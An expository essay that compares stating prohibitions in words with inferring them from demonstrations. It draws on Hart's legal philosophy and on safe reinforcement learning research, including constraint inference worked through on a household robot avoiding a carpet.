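# Stating prohibitions in language versus showing them through demonstrations

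## What a prohibition is, and two ways to convey one

A prohibition specifies what an agent must not do, whatever its task. The agent can be a child, a driver, a household robot or a language model. Someone can convey a prohibition by putting it into words, or by letting the agent watch an expert who respects it and work out what the expert was avoiding. Lawyers know the pair as legislation and precedent. Computer scientists faced the same choice when they began to build machines that learn how to act. Safe reinforcement learning trains agents by trial and error under stated limits, while constraint inference tries to recover unstated limits from recordings of expert behaviour.

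### Two fathers and a hat

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart compares the two in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, the seventh chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). One father, before going to church, tells his son that men and boys must all take their hats off when they go in. Another father takes his hat off as he walks in and says, "Look: this is the right way to behave on such occasions."

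The boy who watches has to decide which features of a single performance he must copy. It may or may not matter that his father used his left hand, took the hat off slowly, put it under the seat, or kept it off until he was outside again. The father may know which of these he cares about, but the gesture doesn't convey it. The boy relies on what he already knows about adults, what they think is important, and what kind of occasion churchgoing is. A pupil without that background would learn much less from the same gesture.

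Hart thinks it naive to say that the boy who hears the rule has it easier because the sentence picks out the features that count and he need only recognise a hat and a church. The boy must still apply general words to particular things, which are not already labelled. Under a rule against vehicles in the park, a motor car is clearly a vehicle, but bicycles, aeroplanes and roller skates share only some of its features, and competent speakers of English can disagree about them. Further rules on how to read "vehicle" will reduce the doubt but not remove it, because they also use general words with borderline cases. Hart calls this feature of rules their open texture. *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument* (2023) recounts that Waismann, a philosopher, had used the term for empirical concepts in 1945.

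In borderline cases, then, a rule works much like an example. Someone deciding about the roller skates must judge whether they are enough like a car, the plain case, in the respects that matter. The boy watching his father had to make the same kind of judgment about his father's gesture. Zeifert, in *Rethinking Hart*, finds the same idea in the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's prototype theory, which holds that people sort things by their likeness to a typical member of the class. Hart still distinguishes the two, because the words of a rule limit which features matter "more permanently and more closely" than a precedent does. He also observes that examples can become definite rules. English courts have no single method for extracting a rule from a past decision, and a later court can narrow the rule by finding a relevant difference or widen it by dropping a restriction. Yet a vast number of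 the rules these courts have built from precedents are as definite as any statute.

Courts have had to decide real borderline cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* describes one from England in 1951, *Garner v Burr*. Parliament had made it an offence to use a vehicle on the road without pneumatic tyres. Lawrence Burr fitted iron wheels to his chicken coop and towed it behind his tractor. The magistrates acquitted him, apparently because a chicken coop is not a vehicle. The appeal court held that the coop was a vehicle for the purposes of the Act, which aimed partly to protect road surfaces. Both courts evidently believed they were applying the word Parliament had chosen.

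Better wording can improve a prohibition only up to a point because, as Hart argues, drafters cannot foresee every case and have not fully settled their own aims. A council that bans vehicles from a park has thought of cars, buses and motorcycles, and has decided that quiet matters more than allowing them in. It has not thought of a child's electric toy car, so it has made no decision about whether quiet matters more than the child's fun, and careful drafting cannot supply one. The council could fix the meaning of "vehicle" as, say, anything with wheels and a motor, but it would then be ruling on the toy car without having considered it. Hart expects fixed rules to work well where one feature dominates almost every case in which it occurs. His example is killing, since the exceptions to a rule against it are few and easy to state. Where the relevant circumstances vary too much, as with taking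 due care, legislators tend to state a loose standard and let courts or agencies work out what it requires case by case.

Legal philosophers still disagree about how serious this problem is. *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (Fuller, 1958) answered an earlier version of Hart's park example with a military truck that local patriots want to set up in the park as a memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle, but it is far from obvious that the rule excludes it. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) reports that Fuller concluded the language of a rule never settles a case by itself. Schauer does not go that far. According to a review on the legal site Jotwell, he agrees with Hart that rules often have a core of plain meaning which people can apply without asking about purposes, but credits Fuller with noticing that American judges sometimes depart from it. *H. L. A. Hart and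 the "Open Texture" of Language* (Bix, 1991) reads Hart as making a recommendation more than a discovery about language: people should apply rules in a way that leaves room for judgment in borderline cases. On that reading, a rule-maker can choose how much room to leave. Engineers who write limits for machines face this choice acutely, because at some point they need a rule that a computer can evaluate.

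### The same thing in symbols

A *state* describes the agent's situation at one moment, such as a robot's position in a house, and an *action* is something the agent can do there. A *transition function* gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. The agent chooses actions using its *policy* π, which assigns a probability to each action in every state. Running a policy once produces a *trajectory* τ, the sequence of states and actions in that run. The *reward* r(s, a) is a number the agent receives for taking action a in state s. The reward encodes the task, and the agent tries to make its total reward large.

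A *constraint* is the formal version of a prohibition. It can be a plain set of forbidden states or actions. More generally, it consists of a *cost function* c(s, a), which assigns a positive penalty to each state and action that breaks the constraint and zero to all others, together with a limit κ on the total. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, credit the standard model, the constrained Markov decision process, to Altman's work of 1999. For runs of H steps, and with plain sums as in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent's problem is

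$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H} r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H} c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le \kappa .$$

The symbol E stands for the expected value, the average over all the trajectories the policy might produce. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward among those whose expected total cost is at most κ. A policy that stays within this limit is *feasible*.

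A limit on expected cost can still permit breaches. If each breach costs 1 and the limit κ is 0.1, a policy that commits one breach in every ten runs is feasible. An ordinary "must not" corresponds to κ = 0, because costs are never negative and so can average zero only if a breach has probability zero. Wachi and colleagues set out several other ways to write a limit. One requires the total cost to stay within κ with probability 1, which is stricter than limiting the average. Another caps the cost at every step. A third caps the probability that the agent ever enters an unsafe state. That probability cannot exceed the expected number of visits to unsafe states, so capping expected visits at the same limit is stricter and can serve as a conservative substitute.

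Some prohibitions allow an act a limited number of times or depend on what the agent did earlier. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2020) collected sentences from crowd workers for hazardous simulated worlds. One sentence permits walking on lava up to five times. Another forbids walking on water after walking on grass, which a cost function can express only if the state records whether the agent has already walked on grass.

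A cost function has no open texture, because it returns a number for every state and action, including borderline cases such as toy cars. Those cases are decided earlier, when somebody or something connects the words of the prohibition to the states and actions they forbid. This step is called *grounding*. *Law and Language* distinguishes a norm from the words that state it. Similarly, an email that makes a request is a string of signs, and the request is distinct from the signs the sender used to make it. A prohibition is likewise distinct from the sentence, the demonstration and the cost function, and each of the three can fail to match it. A *misspecification* is a mismatch between the prohibition the teacher intended and the one the agent received or assumed.

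### Goals, prices and walls

A prohibition is easily confused with several other things, one of which is a goal. The philosopher Robert Nozick held that rights are "side constraints" on action, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* gives an example. Suppose that A can stop W from murdering three people only by killing B, who has done nothing. If the rule against murder were a goal of minimizing murders, A should kill B. As a side constraint, the rule forbids A to kill B, because it governs A's own acts and not the total number of murders. The AI company Anthropic uses the same structure for its language model Claude. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a document on how the model should behave, contains a short list of "hard constraints" that forbid Claude ever to assist an attack with biological weapons but do not require it to prevent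 all such attacks. Anthropic concedes that this has unattractive results in some cases and accepts them for the sake of predictability. The structure also means that an agent can always satisfy every hard constraint at once by refusing to act, whereas two goals can easily conflict.

A prohibition also differs from a penalty. If an engineer subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the agent does the forbidden thing, the agent will still do it whenever the gain exceeds the penalty. The legal counterpart is a *liability rule*, under which anyone who pays due compensation may cross a boundary. Under a *property rule*, no one may cross if the owner refuses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Nozick wavered between the two.

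Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, a paper on constraints in deep learning, argue that the distinction between a prohibition and a penalty matters in practice, even though a large enough penalty will usually keep an agent away from a forbidden square. In their example, the task is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below some limit ε between 0 and 1. The answer is x = arcsin ε, exactly at the limit. If a penalty with weight w replaces the limit, the task becomes minimising cos x + w sin x. This sum is concave, so its lowest points lie at the ends of the range. For any w below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where sin x is 1 and breaks the limit. For any w above 1, it is at 0, which respects the limit but gives the highest possible value of cos x. At w = 1 the two ends tie, so no weight gives the right answer. For convex problems, roughly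 those whose curves bend only upwards, a suitable weight normally exists, though someone still has to find it.

Ramirez and colleagues have another objection, which also applies to convex problems. Lowering a penalty's weight relaxes the requirement as surely as raising a stated limit does, but it looks like routine tuning rather than a visible change to the requirement. They don't object to penalties for soft preferences. Yang and colleagues point out that very large penalties can destabilise training and leave an agent that doesn't move at all.

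A prohibition can still have exceptions. Hart considers someone who breaks a promise to visit a friend because another person is dangerously ill. The illness is a good excuse, but the rule about keeping promises still stands, since "A rule that ends with the word 'unless …' is still a rule." In the formal version, an exception changes which states and actions carry a cost. A penalty that a large enough gain can outweigh leaves them all forbidden in name, but an agent with enough to gain can ignore the prohibition.

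A prohibition differs from a physical limit, such as a wall, because the agent can still take the forbidden action. Rules, in Hart's phrase, do not "bind as fetters bind". The Fraser Institute's *Theory of Rights* (2022) describes Nozick's view that a person alone in the world would be limited only by the laws of physics. In the formal model, those laws belong to the transition function, so a robot that drives at a wall stays where it is. Someone who watches an agent avoid a place often cannot tell whether the cause is a prohibition or a physical limit without knowing what the agent could have done.

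### The carpet

In the example used from here on, a household robot has to reach a goal on the far side of a living room. It earns a reward of −1 for every step, so it does best by taking as few steps as possible. There are four ways to reach the goal.

| Way to the goal | Steps | Crosses the carpet |
|---|---|---|
| Straight over the carpet | 4 | yes |
| Through the kitchen | 6 | no |
| Through the study | 6 | no |
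| Over the balcony | 10 | no |

The owner wants nothing on the carpet. Formally, the state is the robot's position, an action is a move to a neighbouring spot, each step has a cost of 1 on the carpet and 0 elsewhere, and the cost limit is 0. The robot starts out knowing the task and the house but not the prohibition.

The owner can tell the robot, "Keep off the carpet." The robot then has to work out which parts of the floor count as carpet, and it will eventually meet unclear cases, such as a doormat or a wet mop that drags over the carpet's fringe. Or the owner can steer the robot to the goal through the kitchen and record the run. This recording is a *demonstration*, a trajectory from an expert who respects the prohibition. The only sign of the prohibition in the recording is that the robot never goes on the carpet.

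The two ways of teaching can differ on four points. The *amount of teaching* is how many sentences, demonstrations and practice runs the agent needs before it respects the prohibition, and how much human effort they take. *Transfer* is how well the learned constraint carries over to a new task, a new layout or new physical rules. *Errors* are cases where the learned constraint is too broad and forbids something the teacher meant to allow, or too narrow and allows something the teacher meant to forbid. *Detection and correction* is how a teacher discovers such an error, ideally before the robot goes onto the carpet, and what it takes to fix it.

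## How an agent learns to obey a stated prohibition

A robot told "Keep off the carpet" must first work out which parts of the floor the sentence forbids, a step called grounding. It must then find a policy that reaches the goal without touching them. *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (Chua, Wang and Yao, 2025) represents grounding as a mapping M : X → C, where X is a set of rules in ordinary language, such as "Do not reveal private data", and C is a set of cost functions. In the second step, the agent takes the cost function as given and looks for the best policy that keeps the cost within the limit.

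In the living room, the second step is easy because the robot has a map. Once the carpet is marked on it, the robot can choose the kitchen or the study without ever having touched the carpet. An agent that has no map, or that must handle thousands of different maps, usually learns by trial and error and tends to break the prohibition while it learns. Much of the research concerns this harder case.

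### HazardWorld: a mask and a number

Yang and colleagues found no standard test for agents that receive prohibitions in free text, so they built one called HazardWorld. The agent moves through a 13-by-13 grid and sees a 7-by-7 window of it. It collects a ball worth 1, a box worth 2 and a key worth 3. Lava, water and grass are scattered across the grid, and in each episode one sentence restricts what the agent may do with one of these three.

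Crowd workers wrote the sentences. Each worker saw a picture of the grid and a few bare facts, such as "lava" and "5", and had to instruct a friend who was about to walk through it. After a student had removed unusable answers, 984 sentences remained, about nine words long on average. They fall into three types:

- *Budgetary* prohibitions limit the number of visits: "Four is the most number of times you can touch water".
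- *Relational* prohibitions set a minimum distance: "There should always be at least 3 squares between you and water".
- *Sequential* prohibitions depend on what happened earlier: "Water will trigger grass to become dangerous."

The last sentence doesn't contain "must not". The agent has to infer from a warning about grass that it is banned from stepping on it, and that the ban starts only after it has touched water.

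Yang and colleagues' agent, POLCO (Policy Optimization with Language Constraints), has two neural networks. The *constraint interpreter* takes the sentence and the current view and produces a mask and a threshold. The mask is a grid the size of the view, with a 1 wherever the interpreter locates something the sentence forbids and a 0 elsewhere. The threshold is the number of visits the sentence allows (κ in the formal model). For sequential prohibitions, the interpreter also keeps a memory of visited cells, so the mask stays almost empty until the trigger occurs. The *policy network* then chooses a move from the view, the mask, the threshold and a running count of how many of the allowed visits the agent has used.

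The interpreter learns first. A random policy wandered through the maps for 5,000 runs, each paired with a training sentence, and the researchers computed the correct mask M for what the agent saw. Training adjusts the interpreter's predicted probabilities M̂ to minimise

$$-\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i,j}\Big[M_{ij}\log \hat M_{ij}+(1-M_{ij})\log(1-\hat M_{ij})\Big].$$

The sum runs over the cells of the view, and |M| is the number of cells. The result is small only if M̂ is close to 1 in the forbidden cells and close to 0 in all others. Somebody therefore had to program the correct grounding for every training sentence before the interpreter could learn to reproduce it.

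The policy network learns second, by trial and error. In each update, the algorithm first changes the policy slightly to raise the expected reward, then moves it to the nearest policy whose estimated cost is within the threshold.

Yang and colleagues trained the agent on 787 of the sentences and tested it on 197 it had not seen, using newly generated maps. In the later version of the study, the agent trained on 10,000 maps and the reward changed at evaluation, which made it harder to pass by repeating habits from the training task. The table gives results from the first version on held-out sentences, with a limit of zero. Each cell shows the average reward, out of a possible 6, followed by the average number of violations per episode.

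| Agent | Budgetary | Relational | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 1.2 / 17.8 | 0.9 / 19.1 | 1.1 / 9.8 |
| POLCO's network, trained on reward alone | 5.7 / 8.0 | 5.1 / 17.3 | 5.8 / 2.5 |
| POLCO's network, trained with a fixed penalty | 0.3 / 0.1 | 0.4 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 4.5 |
| POLCO | 5.0 / 1.9 | 1.1 / 0.0 | 5.1 / 1.0 |

The first version reports 76% fewer violations than the baselines on average, and the later one reports up to 11 times the reward and 1.8 times fewer violations. These ratios make the agent look better than its absolute results do. When told never to touch something, POLCO touched it about twice per episode. It obeyed relational prohibitions perfectly, but earned hardly more reward than an agent moving at random. It did better when the instruction permitted some visits. With a limit of four, it stayed 1.1 below the limit on average and earned a reward of 5.1.

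Most of the remaining breaches seem to come from the policy rather than from misread sentences. The interpreter marked 96% of cells correctly for budgetary sentences, 92% for sequential ones and 81% for relational ones. When Yang and colleagues replaced its output with the correct masks and thresholds, violations under a budget of zero fell only from 1.9 to 1.5.

Yang and colleagues also moved their trained agents to Lavawall, a grid with the same rewards and movement rules in which lava is the only hazard. When no lava visits were allowed, POLCO earned a reward of 3.7 with 2.9 violations, while the network trained on reward alone had 54.7 violations. The network trained with a fixed penalty earned only 1.8 but never touched the lava, so it beat POLCO by 1.8 to 0.8 on the researchers' combined score, reward minus violations. The two tied when two visits were allowed, and POLCO scored higher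 when four were allowed.

### Predicting the cost from the text

POLCO's dependence on programmed masks is a serious limitation, because anyone who can program the mask for a sentence could give it directly to the agent. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) removes the need for these masks by using knowledge from language models already trained on large amounts of text.

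Their method compares two pieces of text. GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI, condenses the human's sentence, which may be wordy or vague, into a short statement of what is off limits. A small program describes the agent's current situation in words, using fixed templates. A second language model, a version of BERT, turns both texts into *embeddings*, lists of numbers that are similar when the texts have similar meanings. With h_c for the prohibition and h_o for the situation, the predicted cost is

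$$\hat c=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \cos(h_c,h_o)>T\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where cos measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction and T is a threshold, 0.4 on the grid. The idea is that a description of an agent standing in lava resembles a sentence about avoiding lava. The policy then trains on these predicted costs and never receives the true ones.

On one HazardWorld layout, after brief extra training that taught the BERT model which prohibitions forbid the same thing, the method caught 98.0% of real violations, and 89.8% of its alarms were correct. Without that training, it caught 86.6% of violations. On a harder layout, where lava covers everything except one winding path, the trained agent broke its prohibition 3.2 times per episode, compared with 6.8 times without the condensing step. Lou and colleagues also asked GPT-4 directly whether each situation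 broke the prohibition. This worked less well, but GPT-4 is too old for the result to indicate how current models would perform.

On some tasks the agent ended up safer than agents trained on the true costs. Lou and colleagues suspect that the predictor wrongly flags risky but permitted moves as violations, so the agent avoids those too. The learned constraint would then be slightly broader than the stated prohibition.

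This method still relies on human specification, though in different places. People wrote the templates that describe each situation and decided which pairs of prohibitions should count as equivalent. The comparison also covers only one moment at a time. An agent on its fifth lava tile may produce the same description as an agent on its first, so the method has no obvious way to enforce a limit on how often something happens or a required order of events.

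### Assigning blame to single steps

*From Text to Trajectory* (Dong, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) compares the sentence stating a prohibition with the agent's whole trajectory so far. One network encodes the sequence of states and actions as an embedding, and BERT does the same for the sentence. Training moves a trajectory's embedding closer to those of the prohibitions it breaks and further from those of the others. Within each trajectory, it also moves the embedding for the moment of the breach closer to the sentence's embedding and those for all earlier moments further away. The system predicts a violation when the trajectory and sentence embeddings are close enough. It detected 98% of violations in a test set, but about a fifth of its positive predictions were wrong.

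This allows prohibitions that an agent can break only over several steps. For example, an agent has 20 hit points, loses 3 on lava and 2 on grass, and must not die. Such prohibitions are hard to learn by trial and error because the agent receives a penalty only when its points run out, perhaps fifteen steps after the first careless move, and gets no information about which steps caused it.

Dong and colleagues therefore added a component that spreads the blame. It predicts a total cost for the prohibition and divides it among the steps before the breach, with the shares trained to add up to the total:

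$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\hat c_t \approx \hat C(y).$$

Here T is the step at which the breach occurs, y is the sentence, Ĉ(y) is the predicted total and ĉ_t is the share of step t. In the hit-point example, steps on lava received larger shares than steps on grass, and the shares grew as the agent's points ran low.

The researchers tested more than 200 prohibitions on a version of HazardWorld's grid and in a simulated robot task, ending each episode at the first breach. On the grid, an agent that ignored the prohibition broke it in 88% of episodes. PPO-Lagrangian, a standard safe-learning algorithm, cut this to 61% when trained on the true cost and to 28% when trained on the predicted cost, with almost the same reward. In the robot task, its breach rates were 26% with the true cost and 19% with the predicted cost. Another algorithm in the robot task showed the largest relative drop, from 41% with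 the true cost to 10% with the predicted cost.

The agent learned better from the predicted cost than from the true cost because the predictions gave it earlier warnings, not because they captured the prohibition better. The true cost stayed at zero until the episode was lost. In the ablation, removing the blame component raised the grid figure for PPO-Lagrangian from 28% to 56%, close to the 61% for the true cost. A hand-written cost function with built-in warnings might have done as well, but Dong and colleagues did not include one in the comparison.

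The system also worked in Lavawall without retraining, where its agent committed violations about as often as an agent trained on the true cost. Still, its agent broke the prohibition in more than a quarter of grid episodes, which is a lot for a rule phrased as "must not". The sentences were also tidier than in the original HazardWorld, because a program generated them from templates by analysing recorded runs. Writing that program took the same knowledge of the environment as writing a cost function by hand.

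### Language models that write the rule down

By 2026 researchers could ask a language model to write the cost function. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, do this for agents that must learn from recordings alone. These recordings contain few or no violations, because collecting them could mean crashing a robot. An agent therefore can't learn from them what a crash is. It may also miss states where a crash hasn't happened yet but is unavoidable, such as when a robot is moving too fast to stop before a wall.

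The language model receives the meaning of each state variable, the prohibition in plain words, and an instruction to err on the side of caution. It returns code for a cost function, which the researchers check against recorded data. The function must flag every recorded violation, if they have any (at most 100 steps), and a share of the safe recordings within a preset range, so that it is cautious without forbidding everything. If it fails, the language model gets a description of the failure and tries again. A learned simulator then predicts what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, and the cost function labels the simulated crashes. Xue and colleagues report safety improvements of over 400% on recordings without violations, compared with the same learning algorithms alone.

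When no violations are on record, the share of safe steps that a function flags can show that it is far too broad, but that share can also fall within the permitted range for a function that misses a real hazard.

Other researchers have language models translate the prohibition into a formal logic. *Linear temporal logic* adds a few operators to ordinary logic, among them G for "always" and F for "eventually". "Keep off the carpet" becomes G ¬carpet, where ¬ means "not". A ban on water after grass becomes G(grass → G ¬water): whenever the agent is on grass, it is never on water from then on. *Signal temporal logic* adds numbers and time windows. It also measures by how much a run satisfies a formula. If the robot must always keep at least c metres from the carpet and d_t is its distance at time t, that margin is

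$$\rho=\min_t\,(d_t-c).$$

If a robot must stay at least 10 centimetres away and never comes closer than 15 centimetres, its margin is 5 centimetres. A negative margin means the robot broke the rule.

*STeP* (Torshizi, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses this margin to steer a robot arm. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, translates the instruction into a formula, and a conventional controller picks movements that keep the margin high. If the robot breaks a requirement, the model receives feedback on which one, when and by how much, and makes a new plan. In 49 simulated combinations of task and constraint, the robot finished the task without a violation 80% of the time, compared with 14% for SmolVLA, a model that goes straight from images and instructions to movements. Part of that gap may exist because the STeP controller works from an explicit description of where every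 object is. The tests on a real table are better evidence of the formula's effect, because they compared STeP with a similar system that lacked the formula, and STeP did up to 45 percentage points better.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) presents *Agent-C*, a system that uses logic to enforce rules about the order of a language model agent's actions. It restricts what the model can generate so that no action breaks a rule, and the paper reports perfect conformance on several benchmarks. Developers can write the rules in a small formal language or have a language model derive them from a written policy. In the second case, the guarantee covers only the derived rules, so if the translation is wrong, the system will enforce the wrong rules.

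How often translation goes wrong depends on the model and the formal language. Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, added single sentences to standard planning puzzles, such as "If you move the red block you must move the yellow block immediately after." They tested four language models, both as planners and as translators into four formal languages. One extra sentence roughly halved performance. Newer models may well do better, but for the models tested, success on the plain puzzles was a poor guide to success on the constrained ones.

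In *T3 Planner* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro translated the instructions, and annotators who knew formal methods checked the syntax and the meaning. In *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026) replaced free translation with a series of questions that have fixed answers, and assembled the formula from those answers. On three benchmarks, this matched or beat the best language models that can run locally and used up to ten times less computing time and energy, which matters for a robot that can't send its instructions to a data centre.

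### Grounding through a camera

A formula about the carpet is useful only if the robot can tell where the carpet is. One shortcut is to have a ready-made vision-language model compare the camera image with a sentence such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier". Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, tried this with CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. In the hardest setting of a driving simulator, the share of catastrophic episodes, those with more than four times the permitted cost, fell from 31.6% to 19.4%, but in the easiest setting it rose from 14.0% to 32.7%. In a separate racing simulator, none of the CLIP scores rose before collisions, so they gave no advance warning. Some of the improvement in the hardest setting may have come from cars driving less.

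In *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard* (2026), the same researchers tested what such a score responds to by applying a CLIP safety score to recorded drives by policies that had never received it. They found that the score mostly measured whether the image looked like a car on a racetrack. It dropped about twenty steps before a collision, when the car has often already turned away from the track. When they negated the captions that described safe driving, the drop was 0.51 standard deviations, compared with 0.53 for the original captions. Two captions that mentioned a collision but not the track produced no clear drop.

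Insensitivity to negation is a problem in a tool for enforcing prohibitions. Tetteh and Fleming contrast their frozen model with the interpreter of Yang and colleagues, which learned from the environment's own costs. Such training links the words to the hazard, but it requires somebody who already knows the right answers.

### What fits into a sentence

Language can express order, counts and exceptions briefly. "Four is the most number of times you can touch water" sets an exact limit in eleven words, whereas watching an expert touch water twice would leave the limit unclear. One HazardWorld sentence, "Grass will surround your boots and protect you from dangerous lava," states both a ban and its exception.

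Prohibitions that involve distances are more easily misunderstood. "At least 3 squares between you and water" keeps the agent at least four steps from the water, while "stay 3 steps away" keeps it at least three steps away, and a hurried speaker may use either for the same rule. POLCO's interpreter also made the most errors on this type of prohibition. The owner of a real robot would also have to specify whether to measure the distance from the robot's centre or from the tip of its arm. Signal temporal logic can express these rules exactly, but somebody has to supply the number and define what to measure.

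Limits on how hard or how smoothly an agent may act are harder still. The categories in HazardWorld, in Dong and colleagues' collection of prohibitions and in the benchmark for STeP cover counts, order, distance, timing and logic, but not force or manner. One prohibition in Dong and colleagues' collection describes a vase as very fragile and forbids the agent to touch it, which is easy to check because any contact is a breach. An owner who wants the vase dusted gently can't use that rule, and "gently" doesn't specify a force in newtons. STeP could enforce a limit on force only if an engineer had added force to its fixed list of measurable conditions. The owner may find it easier to guide the robot's arm over the vase once. If the arm has a force sensor, the recording contains the force applied at every moment, although it doesn't show how much more the vase could have withstood.

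## How an agent infers a prohibition from demonstrations

An expert who respects a prohibition never performs the forbidden act, so the robot has to infer the prohibition from the act's absence. When the owner steers the robot to its goal through the kitchen, none of the six recorded steps is on the carpet. The recording would look the same if the owner had no objection to the carpet and only wanted to check on the soup. Many permitted acts are also missing from the recording, such as going onto the balcony.

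The owner took six steps around the carpet when crossing it would have taken four. The task rewards short routes, so the robot needs another explanation for the two extra steps, and a prohibition on crossing the carpet would provide one. *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* (Stocking, McPherson and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car behind another car that suddenly swerves. Both drivers want to follow the road without hitting anything, so the car behind can infer an obstacle and start to avoid it before its own sensors detect it.

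### Four premises, and how each can fail

The step from a detour to a prohibition rests on four premises:

1. The expert wanted the reward that the learner assumes.
2. The expert knew of the better way.
3. The expert could have taken it.
4. The expert did not take it.

If all four hold, a prohibition is a good explanation of the detour, but if any of them is false, the detour may have another cause.

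*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes Beth, who wants to eat at a vegetarian café. The shortest way there passes a doughnut shop. Beth knows she would give in if she walked past it, so she takes a longer street. In an experiment with 120 people, those who saw her path rated "avoiding temptation" as the most plausible explanation. A learner that assumes Beth wants only a short walk to the café would conclude that the doughnut street is forbidden. A robot acting on that conclusion would avoid the street unnecessarily, since doughnuts do not tempt it.

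If a noodle shop on the way has closed, Beth may instead have taken the same path because she wanted noodles and didn't know about the closure. Likewise, an owner who wrongly believes that the living-room door is locked will go round by the kitchen, and the recording will be identical to one made by an owner who is protecting the carpet. Evans and colleagues deal with this by inferring wants, beliefs and biases together, but then a few observed actions often fit several explanations.

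*Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines the premise that the expert could have taken the better way. In its simulations, two robots carry an object together, and one has a hidden fault, such as a joint that turns only part of the way. If that robot never makes a certain movement, the movement may be impossible for it, or the task may not have required it. The healthy robot also compensates for the fault, which helps conceal it. Ye and colleagues used this compensation as evidence by inferring which fault would best explain the behaviour of both robots. With arms on mobile bases and 475 candidate faults, the error in the inferred fault, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.190 after one demonstration to 0.009 after eight. When they used only the faulty robot's actions, the error after eight demonstrations was 0.042.

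Ye and colleagues were looking for physical limits, but a learner can also mistake a physical limit, such as a sofa that blocks the way over the carpet, for a prohibition. Most methods don't try to separate the two. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee and Sastry (2019) count both a 100 km/h speed limit and a car's limited engine power as constraints, since both keep certain behaviour out of the recordings.

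The last premise makes the basic method vulnerable to demonstrators' errors. If a demonstrator carelessly steps on the carpet even once, the method rules out a prohibition on stepping there.

### Maximum likelihood constraint inference

Chou, Berenson and Ozay reasoned in 2018 that if the expert passed up a better route, that route must run through something forbidden. But a route runs through many places, and they gave no principled way to decide which was most likely to be forbidden. Scobee and Sastry later ranked the candidates by how probable each would make the demonstrations. Their learner knows the map, how actions move the agent, and the reward, but not the constraint, which is a set C of forbidden states or actions.

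The method needs a model of how experts choose, and Scobee and Sastry take theirs from work by Ziebart and colleagues in 2008. An expert usually picks good trajectories but sometimes picks worse ones, and the probability of a trajectory grows exponentially with its total reward R(τ):

$$P(\tau\mid C)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{e^{\beta R(\tau)}}{Z(C)} & \text{if } \tau \text{ avoids } C\\[2mm] 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}\qquad Z(C)=\sum_{\tau\text{ avoids }C}e^{\beta R(\tau)} .$$

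Z(C) is the total weight of all trajectories that C permits, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number β measures how strictly the expert pursues the reward. At β = 0 the expert chooses among the permitted trajectories at random, and as β grows the expert comes closer to always choosing the permitted trajectory with the highest reward. The formula is exact only when each action has one certain outcome, but later methods extend the approach to actions with uncertain outcomes.

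If the learner has N independent demonstrations, their joint probability is the product of the single ones:

$$P(D\mid C)=\frac{1}{Z(C)^N}\prod_{\tau\in D}e^{\beta R(\tau)} ,$$

provided that C rules out none of them. If it does rule one out, the probability is zero. The product on the right is the same for every C, so the likeliest constraint is the one with the smallest Z(C). To make Z(C) small, the learner must forbid the trajectories with the most weight, which are the ones that an expert under no constraint would most probably have chosen. Writing P₀ for the probabilities when nothing is off limits, the problem becomes

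$$C^*=\arg\max_C\; P_0(\tau \text{ breaks } C)\quad\text{subject to no demonstration in } D \text{ breaking } C .$$

The learner looks for the rule that an unconstrained expert would have been most likely to break but that the expert in the demonstrations never broke.

### The carpet in numbers

With β = 1, the four-step route over the carpet has weight e⁻⁴ ≈ 0.0183. The kitchen and the study, at six steps each, have weight e⁻⁶ ≈ 0.0025. The ten-step balcony has a weight of only 0.00005. Leaving it out for now changes the probability of a single run by about 2% at most, and that of three runs in a row by about 5% at most. If nothing is off limits, the probability of a kitchen run is

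$$\frac{e^{-6}}{e^{-4}+e^{-6}+e^{-6}}\approx 0.107 .$$

If the carpet is off limits, its weight drops out of the sum and the probability rises to a half.

| Off limits | Probability of one kitchen run | Probability of three in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.107 | 0.0012 |
| Carpet | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Carpet and study | 1 | 1 |

One kitchen run is thus 4.7 times as probable if the carpet is prohibited as if there is no prohibition. Three such runs together are about 103 times as probable.

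This factor depends on how much the expert gave up. If the route over the carpet saves d steps, the factor for one run is 1 + e^(βd)/2. A shortcut that saves four steps instead of two would raise it from 4.7 to about 28. Keeping the two-step shortcut but doubling β to 2 would have the same effect. If the carpet saved nothing, the factor would be only 1.5. A teacher who wants to show that a place is forbidden should therefore choose a task in which going there would help a lot.

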